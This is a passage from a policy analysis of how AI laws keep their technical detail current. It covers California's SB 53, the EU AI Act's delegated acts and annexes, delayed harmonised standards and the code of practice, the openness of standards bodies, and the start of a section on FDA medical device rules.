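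American law has long let organisations reduce their liability by showing that they have an "effective" compliance system, in fields from environmental protection to health care. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec reviewed the evidence in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She found little support for the assumption that these systems reduce misconduct, and a growing body of evidence that they don't. They may largely serve to make a company look respectable and lower its legal risk.

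Her criticism applies only partly to the new state laws. A company gains from a compliance system that exists only for show when the law rewards it for having one. SB 53 offers no such reward, and it makes breaking the framework a violation in itself. But it rewards companies for drafting their frameworks cautiously, and their lawyers may be better at that than their engineers are at reducing risk.

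*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, companies had made the work more routine and professional, and more of them used guidelines and software tools. But staff often lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often didn't suit the product they were working on.

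These studies are better at showing what companies do than whether it works. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. An interview can establish that a company holds safety reviews but is a poor way to find out whether they prevent harm. The studies also cover topics from fairness and privacy to safety, so the review is indirect evidence about catastrophic risks. It suggests that process duties can change more than paperwork if the people responsible have the time and authority to act on what they find. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators hold companies accountable for substance rather than procedure. They also suggest that the prospect of regulation can lead companies to build capacity, which may be one benefit of passing a law before its details are ready.

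### What happens when officials decide case by case

Officials, too, can end up deciding what an unclear requirement means, and they may not put their decision in writing. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amounted to a licensing system in practice.

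Developers had no published technical test showing which models would bring this kind of intervention, or how to avoid it. The government benefited because it could act quickly on a worrying model, without first finding a measure that experts agreed on. No legislature could have amended a statute in the 19 days before the models returned.

A vague safety duty creates uncertainty for later developers as well as the first. When a court decides that a company failed to take reasonable care, it normally publishes its reasons, so other companies can adjust and the duty can gradually become more precise. When officials decide a case without publishing a test, other companies learn very little, and the tenth case is as uncertain as the first. The export limits on computers in the 1990s measured danger poorly, but exporters at least knew the number and could argue about it.

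### An objection that fits every law

Critics of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act called terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" unclear, and said that state officials lacked the resources to enforce such laws well. Salib accepts that these criticisms aren't exactly wrong, but argues that they would apply to any law, since every law contains some broad terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He thinks broad terms have an advantage in AI because nobody yet knows the best precautions. He argues that critics should reject a bill for vagueness only if they can describe a better one and have reason to think a legislature will pass it.

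Critics can call a rule too specific as easily as they can call it too vague. No number fits its purpose exactly, so a critic who opposes both vague duties and precise thresholds can oppose every possible bill. Salib is right that neither complaint is enough on its own. But vagueness comes in degrees, and objecting to it can be useful when it leads to a specific repair. Early critics of SB 1047 said that it did not make clear when an AI system had meaningfully caused a disaster. Its sponsors responded by excluding, among other things, harms from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere, which made the bill clearer without requiring a new test.

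Salib also predicted that states might copy one well-drafted law instead of each writing their own, which is roughly what Illinois did. But the version that spread relied mainly on companies' own frameworks. The open-ended duty he defended in New York's bill was dropped in the final negotiations.

### Starting with principles and adding rules later

*From Principles to Rules* proposes that policymakers first require developers to follow broad safety principles, have regulators closely oversee how they do it, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. As good practice became clear, the regime would probably rely more on specific rules. Schuett and his co-authors base this proposal on the assumptions that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

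Kaplow's cost comparison supports this order, since detail becomes more worthwhile once a field settles and more firms enter it. Writing rules too early may not even give companies the certainty they want. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) quotes a warning from Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, that "untested" guardrails "are more likely to raise uncertainty than lower it".

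Regulators may also move to rules for the wrong reasons. Yoo describes a UK Treasury complaint that risk-averse regulators adopt rules because these limit their discretion and so protect them from criticism. A regulator should therefore have to show that a practice works before making it compulsory. Adoption by most companies is not enough, since they may have settled on a test because it is cheap or because their models pass it.

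The proposal depends most on close oversight, which is also the easiest part for a government to leave out. If nobody supervises how developers apply a principle, they face the full uncertainty of an open-ended duty, and the regulator doesn't gain the experience it needs to write better rules. SB 1047 would have helped in one respect. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and regulators could have compared those records to find out which methods worked.

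SB 53 requires a narrower review. Each year from 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including those that determine which models and developers it covers. The law doesn't require anyone to examine the published frameworks and propose which of their practices should become binding.

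## How do delegated acts and updatable annexes work?

The state department that reviews California's law can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can make some changes of this kind itself. The Act's drafters put much of the detail they expected to change, such as the list of high-risk uses, in annexes and gave the Commission power to amend them by delegated act.

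### What legislators may hand over

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) allows a law to give the Commission power to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and legislators must decide the essential elements themselves. They can keep the right to veto each delegated act within a set period and the right to revoke the power. To use either right, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council, where national governments vote, needs a qualified majority.

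The treaty does not define "essential". Roughly, political choices are essential and technical ones are not, but the two are hard to separate when a technical detail determines who has to comply. For example, raising the AI Act's computing threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would change only one digit, but on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts it would take about 53 of 77 models out of the presumption at the end of 2026.

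Article 291 provides for implementing acts when a law needs to be applied under uniform conditions across the EU. They cannot amend the law. A committee of member states' representatives supervises the Commission, and Parliament cannot veto the acts. In 2017 Parliament objected to a draft renewing the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, but the Commission renewed the approval for five years.

This difference in control causes disputes when legislators decide which kind of act to allow. According to the European Parliament's activity report for 2019 to 2024, Parliament often wanted delegated acts while the Council and the Commission favoured implementing acts. Sometimes the two legislators could not agree on who should supervise later changes, so they allowed neither kind of act and wrote the details into the statute, where they are hardest to change.

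### What the Commission may change in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 97*, from the same official online text as Article 51, lists 14 provisions that allow delegated acts. The table groups them by subject.

| What the Commission may change | Provisions |
|---|---|
| The conditions under which a system used in a listed way escapes high-risk status | 6(6), 6(7) |
| The list of high-risk uses (Annex III) | 7(1), 7(3) |
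| The contents of technical documentation for high-risk systems (Annex IV) | 11(3) |
| How assessors check high-risk systems (Annexes VI and VII), and which systems need an outside assessor | 43(5), 43(6) |
| The contents of the maker's declaration of conformity (Annex V) | 47(5) |
| The computing threshold and benchmarks for systemic risk | 51(3) |
| The criteria for designating models with systemic risk (Annex XIII) | 52(4) |
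| The documentation for general-purpose models (Annexes XI and XII), and how to measure what goes in it | 53(5), 53(6) |
| Duties that overlap with other product laws (added in 2026) | 2(13) |
| The codes that describe what each assessor is competent to check (Annex XIV, added in 2026) | 30(2) |

The twelve older powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, and the two new ones for five years from 27 July 2026. Each renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

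The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the annex's eight existing areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets out eleven criteria for judging this, including how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it and how reversible the harm is. To remove a use, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

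The powers also differ in how much they oblige the Commission to act. It may amend Annex III but doesn't have to. It must update the computing threshold, but it judges when a change is needed. Only some of the powers added in 2026 have a deadline.

### One amendment from start to finish

Suppose the Commission wanted to add AI systems used in debt collection, which some stakeholders have asked it to classify as high-risk. It would go through these steps:

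1. The Commission gathers evidence and compares the risk with that of uses already in Annex III.
2. It consults experts chosen by each member state. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time, and their experts may attend the meetings. The Commission usually also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council on the same day.
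4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can reject the whole act but can't rewrite any of it. If both say early that they won't object, the wait ends.
5. If neither has objected, the Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal and it enters into force, possibly with a later date for companies to comply.

The EU's sustainability reporting standards, a delegated act under an accounting law, took thirteen months to get from an advisory body's draft to publication in the Official Journal. The advisory body delivered its draft in November 2022, and the Commission invited comments on its own version in June 2023. Parltrack, a website that follows files through the European Parliament, records the later steps. The Commission adopted the act on 31 July, and the record lists an initial two-month examination period under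 21 August. Some members tabled a motion to object on 11 October, Parliament voted on it a week later, and the file was closed without an objection on 31 October. The standards were published on 22 December, almost five months after adoption.

The AI Act allows three months for objections, which is a month longer. If the evidence is ready and the period isn't extended, a simple change might take seven months: three to draft and discuss, three to wait for objections and one to publish. Adding a new high-risk use would probably take much longer because the evidence has to be gathered and reviewed first. The Commission began asking member states about Annex III in May 2025 and reported a year later. A year of review, six months of drafting, six months for objections with the extension and a month for publication add up to just over two years.

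A delegated act takes roughly four to seven months from adoption to publication. Ordinary legislation took an average of 20 months from the Commission's proposal to signature between 2019 and 2024, according to the European Parliament's activity report. Neither figure includes preparation. Delegated acts are faster mainly because Parliament and the Council do not negotiate the wording. The rushed Digital Omnibus, however, took legislators eight months, hardly longer than the seven a delegated act can take.

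### The powers added in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the Commission three more powers to adopt delegated acts. The most far-reaching concerns products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, which already have their own EU safety laws. Where one of those laws protects people at least as well as a duty in the AI Act, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping or human oversight, the Commission can limit the AI Act duty for that product. It must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. If it adopts them on that date and the objection period lasts three to six months, manufacturers would know which duties apply to them six to nine months before the postponed rules for such products take effect in August 2028.

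Deciding whether two laws give equivalent protection is partly technical, but mistakes would leave people less safe. A medical device law may require a manufacturer to manage risks without mentioning bias in training data. If the Commission treated the two risk management duties as equivalent, the manufacturer could stop looking for that bias. The amending regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, so a court could strike down an exemption that caused one, but only after somebody had noticed the problem and sued.

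The second new power concerns Annex XIV, which sorts AI systems by code so that each outside assessor can show which types it is competent to check. There are codes for systems that process text, systems that process images and video, and generative AI. Another code covers "other emerging AI technologies" and includes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Commission can add, withdraw or move codes "in light of technical progress", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These codes suit an updatable annex. If agents turn out to need different testing skills from other new systems, the Commission can give them their own code without changing anyone's basic rights or duties.

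The third power concerns machinery. Legislators removed machines from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties and told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into an annex of the EU's machinery law. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The objection period is two months and can be extended by another two.

If the Commission never updates Annex III, the old list stays in force. But missing the machinery deadline would leave makers of AI-controlled machines with neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor their replacements. The deadline is meant to prevent this gap, but the regulation contains no fallback requirements in case the act is late.

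Legislators also took some powers away. The Commission was due to set a binding template for the plans that providers use to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027 instead. Providers will have more flexibility but less certainty that a particular plan is good enough.

### Does the Commission use its powers?

Across EU law, the Commission uses its delegated powers often. Parliament received 166 delegated acts in its 2009 to 2014 term, 646 in the next and 901 in the one after that. These figures cover every subject from farming to finance, and they count acts, so they don't show how many powers the Commission has left unused. The activity report also criticises the Commission for adopting many acts late. Parliament then had to use a special procedure to approve them before the objection period ended.

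The European Commission has so far changed neither the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, nor its computing threshold. It must review the list every year. Its first review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026 and proposed no changes to the list.

For the review, the Commission received 547 responses to a public consultation and examined 3,791 incidents collected in an OECD database from January 2024 to May 2025. About 30 per cent of the incidents deserved a closer look, and a third of those, roughly 380, seemed to fall within the areas in Annex III. The Commission found that a "considerable number" of these were in a listed area but not clearly covered by any listed use. Many involved political disinformation. It marked such cases for monitoring, along with debt collection, AI companions and chatbots that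 offer mental health support.

The Commission's main reason was that the high-risk rules did not apply yet, so nobody had practical experience of them. Many member states said the same. This is reasonable, because legislators had finished the list only two years earlier and the incident database consisted mostly of brief summaries of press reports. But two months later legislators postponed the rules, which also postpones the experience the Commission is waiting for. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, even the power to amend the list applies only from 2 December 2027. No system counts as high-risk until the section on classification applies, according to a presentation on the Council of the EU's website.

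The review also overstated support for the existing list, because the Commission counted everyone who left the question about Annex III blank as satisfied with the annex. About a fifth of respondents proposed changes.

### What a delegated act cannot reach

The Commission may be unable to add AI companions to Annex III, because it can add uses only within the eight areas already listed. It concluded that most mental health chatbots fit none of the current uses, and none of the areas obviously covers a chatbot that somebody confides in at home. If AI companions need regulating as high-risk, legislators may have to create a ninth area. The Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

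The Commission cannot change the Act's list of banned practices either. The May 2026 review found that the existing bans did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added both to the list in July, and the new bans took effect on 2 December. They did this before the Commission had used its own powers to change the high-risk list or the threshold. They could move quickly because the Digital Omnibus was already under negotiation and the harm was easy to understand. A less obvious gap, such as one in the rules for credit scoring, might have taken years to fix.

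The Commission also can't use delegated acts to change basic definitions. An AI system in a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the original definition of that term was so unclear that it risked covering too many systems. The Commission could only have explained that definition in guidance. The 2026 amendments narrowed it, so that a feature designed only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger somebody.

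Adjusting the threshold would also not fix the larger mistake of regulating individual models, if regulating the companies that build them proved to be the right approach. A delegation only helps with changes that its drafters expected. The President's power to raise the 1998 threshold for computer exports, for example, was little help once the unit it was measured in was outdated.

Even the procedure for updating laws can become outdated. The Lisbon Treaty introduced delegated acts in 2009, but at the start of the 2019 term more than 100 older EU laws still used the procedure that delegated acts were meant to replace. Legislators converted only some of these laws in the following five years.

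### Should officials decide who is regulated?

When the Commission adds a use to Annex III, companies that were free to sell a product must document it, test it and put it under human oversight, or face fines. No elected body has voted for that particular change. Critics can reasonably argue that a decision of this size belongs in the statute.

Elected legislators chose the eight areas, set the test for adding to them and can veto additions, but the veto is weaker than it sounds. An objection needs 361 votes, a majority of Parliament's 720 seats, so absences help the act to pass. Between 2009 and 2024 Parliament objected to 16 delegated acts, fewer than 1% of those it received. This may be partly because the Commission has an incentive to prepare acts well and drop any that are likely to fail. But Parliament also has limited time and staff for technical files, and it rarely sends anyone to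 the expert meetings where a draft is still easy to change.

The objection is strongest when the Commission decides whom the law protects, as it does when it removes a high-risk use or limits a duty. The companies that benefit will follow the change closely, while the people who lose protection may never hear of it. The objection is much weaker for a new code for assessors. A legislature could therefore require a vote in favour before the first kind of change takes effect and keep the silent procedure for the second. Changes that need a vote would be slower, but still faster than a full amendment of the law.

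US agencies also write binding rules under powers from Congress, but usually more slowly, as the history of workplace exposure limits showed. Congress can't keep a European-style veto over these rules, because the Supreme Court ruled that out in 1983. Overturning a rule therefore takes a new law, which the President can veto.

The courts have become a bigger constraint on US agencies since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they must now decide for themselves what it means. An agency that tried to bring AI models under an old law by reinterpreting a vague term would therefore run a serious risk of losing. The Court accepted that Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a particular term. American legislators who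 want an AI threshold to stay current would be wise to say in the statute who may change it, on what evidence and within what limits, much as the AI Act does.

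## Can technical standards carry the detail instead of the law?

Delegated acts cover only a small part of the AI Act's technical detail. For most of it, such as how to manage a system's risks or test its accuracy, the EU relies on standards written by private bodies, as it has for other products since 1985. Engineers can revise a standard without a vote in Parliament, so standards should suit requirements whose methods are still immature. But the first AI standard with legal effect arrived in October 2026, two months after the first duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin. Legislators had already postponed those duties, partly because the standards were late.

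### How a private document gets legal force

EU product laws of this type contain only "essential requirements", such as a duty to make a toy or a machine safe, and leave the methods to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It works like this:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
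2. A committee of experts, who join through their national standards bodies, writes a draft. The national bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry.
3. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and with its own request. It can refuse to cite the standard but has no power to rewrite the technical content.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal. A product that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity.
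5. Parliament or a member state can still object formally, and the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. An authority that doubts a product built to the standard has to show that it breaks the law, whereas a company that uses its own method has to justify it. The presumption covers only the articles of the law that an annex to the standard matches to its clauses, so following a standard on logging gives no protection against a complaint about accuracy.

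CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee for AI, in June 2021. In its guidance on AI standards, the European Commission lists the ten areas it asked them to cover: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission decided that the standard's aims and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

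### From Article 9 to a draft standard

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The risk that remains must be "acceptable". The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which metrics to use.

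CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18228, turns this duty into a procedure. The national bodies received it for enquiry in May 2026. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would follow it roughly as follows:

1. Managers adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company writes down its criteria.
2. The company describes what the software is for and how customers might misuse it, for example by letting it reject applicants without anyone reading their applications.
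3. It identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. A model trained on past hiring decisions might rank women lower, for instance.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria.
5. It reduces the risks that are too high, taking the types of measure in a set order of preference, and checks that the measures work.
6. It judges the remaining risks one by one and then together, keeps a file of all this, and reviews it as information comes in from customers.

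This is far more useful to an engineer than Article 9. But the draft sets out a procedure and "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so each provider decides how much risk is too much. One company might accept a gap of three percentage points between the shares of men and women it shortlists, and another might accept ten. Both could follow the draft if they had objective criteria to support their figures, although discrimination law would still apply to them.

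That is a reasonable choice, since the committee's members probably could not have agreed on one figure for hiring software, exam scoring and border control. But the standard probably won't end companies' uncertainty, because a provider can follow every step and still have an authority challenge the risk it accepted.

The draft also directs providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", defined as what people currently accept as good practice. This need not include the latest research if that is still experimental. The definition keeps untested methods out of compliance work, but many of the best methods for finding dangerous behaviour in AI are experimental, and a provider could use the definition to leave them out for years.

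### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee started from a text that was still changing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed.

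In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure for the late AI standards to support the committee drafting them, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. A draft approved at the enquiry could now be published without the usual second vote. This saves months, but the national bodies lose their chance to reject changes that the committee makes in response to comments.

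The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, so it now gives a presumption of conformity. It covers how a provider organises its work, whatever the sector. A provider that follows it is presumed to have suitable procedures, but gets no presumption that its product is accurate or robust. The other standards were still in development in late October.

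Almost three years and five months passed between the request and this first citation. Standards usually take two to four years to write, so the committee was not unusually slow. Its first deadline allowed only 23 months for ten subjects, several of which had no settled methods.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators chose these fixed dates over a Commission plan to link the start to when the standards were ready. They blamed the postponement both on late standards and on member states that had not yet set up the authorities to supervise companies.

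### Did the model prevent premature detail or fail to supply any?

There is a good argument that the model worked. Legislators had not written a test method into the Act, so they did not have to repeal a bad one. A test method written into the Commission's 2021 proposal would have predated ChatGPT, and companies might by now have built their products around it. The essential requirements stayed in place despite the delay, and legislators mainly had to change the dates.

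But standards are voluntary, so the duties could legally have begun in August 2026 without them. Each provider would have chosen its own method and defended it if an authority asked. Legislators decided that this would cost companies too much, which suggests that the essential requirements could not work without standards. The Act avoided lock-in while its duties were not in force, but so would any statute whose duties were delayed.

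The immaturity of AI testing does not explain the whole delay, because standards for procedures are late too, not only those for measurements. The quality management standard came first but missed the original deadline by more than a year, and the risk management standard had only reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. Standards are also late in other fields. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from a German commission on workplace safety standards, notes that the European Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market. Reaching consensus among dozens of national bodies takes time even when the engineering is well understood.

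Civil society groups opposed the postponement, and they have a strong case on some points. Applicants for jobs and loans will wait 16 months longer for protection. Some of the duties hardly depend on a standard, such as keeping logs, giving customers instructions and making sure that a person can overrule the system. Legislators could have started with these and postponed only the duties that need agreed measurements, such as accuracy and robustness. But many countries lacked the national authorities needed to enforce even the first group.

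The delay also exempts more products from the rules. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold to a private employer in November 2027 would qualify. The exemption gives companies a reason to put off significant design changes, including ones that would make a product safer. Most AI products change often, which limits how long the exemption lasts.

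The companies that will have to follow the standards also send experts to write them, and they have now seen that late standards lead to later duties, which could give them a reason to stall. That doesn't prove that anyone did, and large companies also wanted the certainty that standards bring. Still, a legislature that postpones a duty whenever its standard is late will find it hard to set a credible deadline next time.

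### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications by implementing act if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline, or deliver a standard that falls short, for instance on fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard is cited or expected within a reasonable time. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from following a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow it must show that its own solution is at least as good, which makes a common specification less voluntary than a standard. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specification.

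Article 41 seems to have been written for failures like these missed deadlines, but the Commission did not adopt common specifications in time. Writing them would have required many of the same experts who were already working on the standards, and officials know no better than the committee which robustness test is right. This fallback helps when a committee is deadlocked or badly run, but it can't do much if nobody has developed the method.

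*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from National Board of Trade Sweden, raises two practical problems. The first is unresolved copyright, which presumably matters most if the Commission wants to reuse text from existing standards. The second is that the Commission planned to extend common specifications to more product laws before reforming the standards system as a whole, which the Board feared would create fragmentation and uncertainty.

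The Commission has since proposed a regulation to replace the main EU law on standards, which dates from 2012. As Adach (2026) describes it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, the proposal would change how the Commission requests standards and uses common specifications, and would add requirements on transparency and participation. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, an interest group for open technology that welcomed the proposal, and notes that the 2012 system adapted poorly to fast-moving fields such as software. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

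Meanwhile, the 2026 amendments require the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's own harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### Why the code of practice got no stronger

Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and it pointed providers to the July 2025 code of practice instead. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a standard can give a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code has a recognised way to show compliance, but it still bears the burden of proof. A company may also decline to sign, as Meta did when the code came out, and show compliance in some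 other way.

Article 56(6) of the original Act let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, although the Act did not explain what that would mean for companies that had not signed. The 2026 regulation removed this power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that a code's legal effect was too limited to need a formal act. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on one that passes.

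This reasoning is slightly circular, since formal approval might have given the code more effect. But the result suits a field with immature methods, because moving a voluntary code closer to law would have made it harder to revise and given companies more reason to fight over each sentence. The drawback is that the Commission has one less way to bring in a provider that stays out.

Even a code written by experts for a handful of companies needs further explanation. Its eighth commitment requires providers to assign responsibility for the most serious risks within the company, across four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret this commitment, with a legal analysis, a comparison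 with other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist. A company trying to find out what the Act expects of its managers may now consult the statute, the code and this report. The report has the most useful details and is the easiest of the three to update, but it is not binding.

### How an old edition keeps its legal force

When a law or standard refers to another document, a dated reference covers only the edition it names, while an undated reference covers the latest edition, including any amendments. Clause 2 of prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard, states this rule and then gives a dated reference to a companion standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, with the last two digits of the year still blank. Once the committee fills in the year, a better edition of the companion standard will change nothing for users of the risk management standard until someone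 revises prEN 18228 as well.

Citations in the Official Journal also refer to a specific dated edition. The Commission cited EN 18286:2026, so the presumption of conformity applies only to that edition. If CEN and CENELEC publish a new edition in 2029, the Commission must review it and adopt another decision before companies that follow the new text get the presumption.

Standards for gymnastic equipment show how long this can take. CEN replaced its 2008 standard for asymmetric bars in 2024 and its 2003 standard for vaulting horses in 2023, according to a decision by the European Commission. The Commission's list still contained the 2008 standard for asymmetric bars until 27 April 2026, according to Intertek's *EU updates harmonised standards general product safety regulation*. For more than a year after experts had replaced the old text, a manufacturer could still get the legal benefit from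 it. Methods for testing AI systems can change much more in that time than gymnastic bars do, and a company has little reason to adopt a better method if the older one protects it in a dispute. The American limits on workplace chemicals, taken mostly from a private list from 1968, stayed fixed in a similar way.

Undated references would keep the law current, but they would let a private committee change companies' legal position, for instance by weakening a test, without any public body checking the change. For rules that affect safety or rights, a dated reference with a deadline for reviewing each new edition seems the better compromise. For example, the Commission could be required to accept or reject a new edition within six months. It would keep control over the content, and outdated editions would stop protecting companies sooner.

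A dated standard can also contain terms whose meaning changes over time. The draft on risk management ties the "state of the art" to what is accepted "at a given time", so a provider using a 2027 edition in 2030 would have to consider the good practice of 2030. This works for procedures but not for fixed numbers or named tests.

### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

An annex to prEN 18228 discusses how to set criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights, a subject that committees standardising bolts or plugs rarely have to consider. The annex is informative, meaning it contains advice and no requirements, but providers will probably follow it because they have little other guidance.

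Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants disclose which clients they represented. The Commission had answered the group's earlier questions in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which pointed to the standards bodies' code of conduct and called transparency one of their key principles. But when the group asked for the documents, officials replied that they did not receive the minutes directly and held no records of the experts' affiliations.

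In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission called standard-setting a private, market-driven activity and described how it supervises the work. Seven officials are registered as observers in the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards. The committee must report every six months on how it involves small companies and civil society. This supervision is fairly thorough on the text of the standards but does less to show outsiders whose interests shaped them.

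Both sides rely on *James Elliott Construction*, an October 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings later cracked, and the dispute turned partly on a European standard for the stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that judges can therefore interpret it. One of its reasons was that the Commission closely supervises how such standards are made.

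Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that if standards are law, the people who write them should be as open as lawmakers are expected to be. The Commission reads the judgment as requiring it to supervise the drafting and check the finished standards, and it tightened its checks afterwards. Those checks make the standards more accountable but probably also delay their publication in the Official Journal. The group's argument for openness is stronger for AI than for crushed stone, because deciding which AI risks to tolerate is partly a political choice.

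On 30 April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked to meet officials to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. The Ombudsman's requests are not binding, so the Commission can decline them, but only publicly.

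Greater openness would not settle who should choose the acceptable level of risk. The draft gives that choice to the company whose product creates the risk, rather than to the committee. If a society wants to limit how much hiring software's error rates can differ between men and women, elected legislators are better placed to set the limit than the company or the committee, perhaps in a delegated act that needs a vote in favour.

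### Law behind a paywall

If harmonised standards are law, people should be able to read them. Standards bodies sell their documents to fund their work. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charged at least 149.80 euros for the draft of EN 18286. At that price, ten standards would cost about 1,500 euros, and each may require buying others. An AI company can easily afford that, but it would probably be a noticeable expense for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the software's maker had to check.

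Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety, but it refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because harmonised standards are part of EU law. The judgment concerned access to documents the Commission holds. It did not abolish copyright in standards or require anyone to publish them online, so most readers still have to pay or file a request.

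If the standards bodies had to publish their standards for free, they would need other funding, and companies that provided it might expect more influence. Public money would avoid that problem. The Commission already gives CEN and CENELEC grants for the AI standards, and the taxpayer-funded American agency NIST publishes its encryption standards for free.

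## How does medical device regulation keep its requirements current?

Unlike the EU with its AI standards, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices may go on sale, writes much of the technical detail itself. It does so in guidance, which it can replace without a vote in Congress. Since the end of 2022, it has also been able to approve a manufacturer's planned changes to a device in advance. This matters because many devices now contain AI models that their makers want to keep improving. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

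### Four layers, from statute to advice

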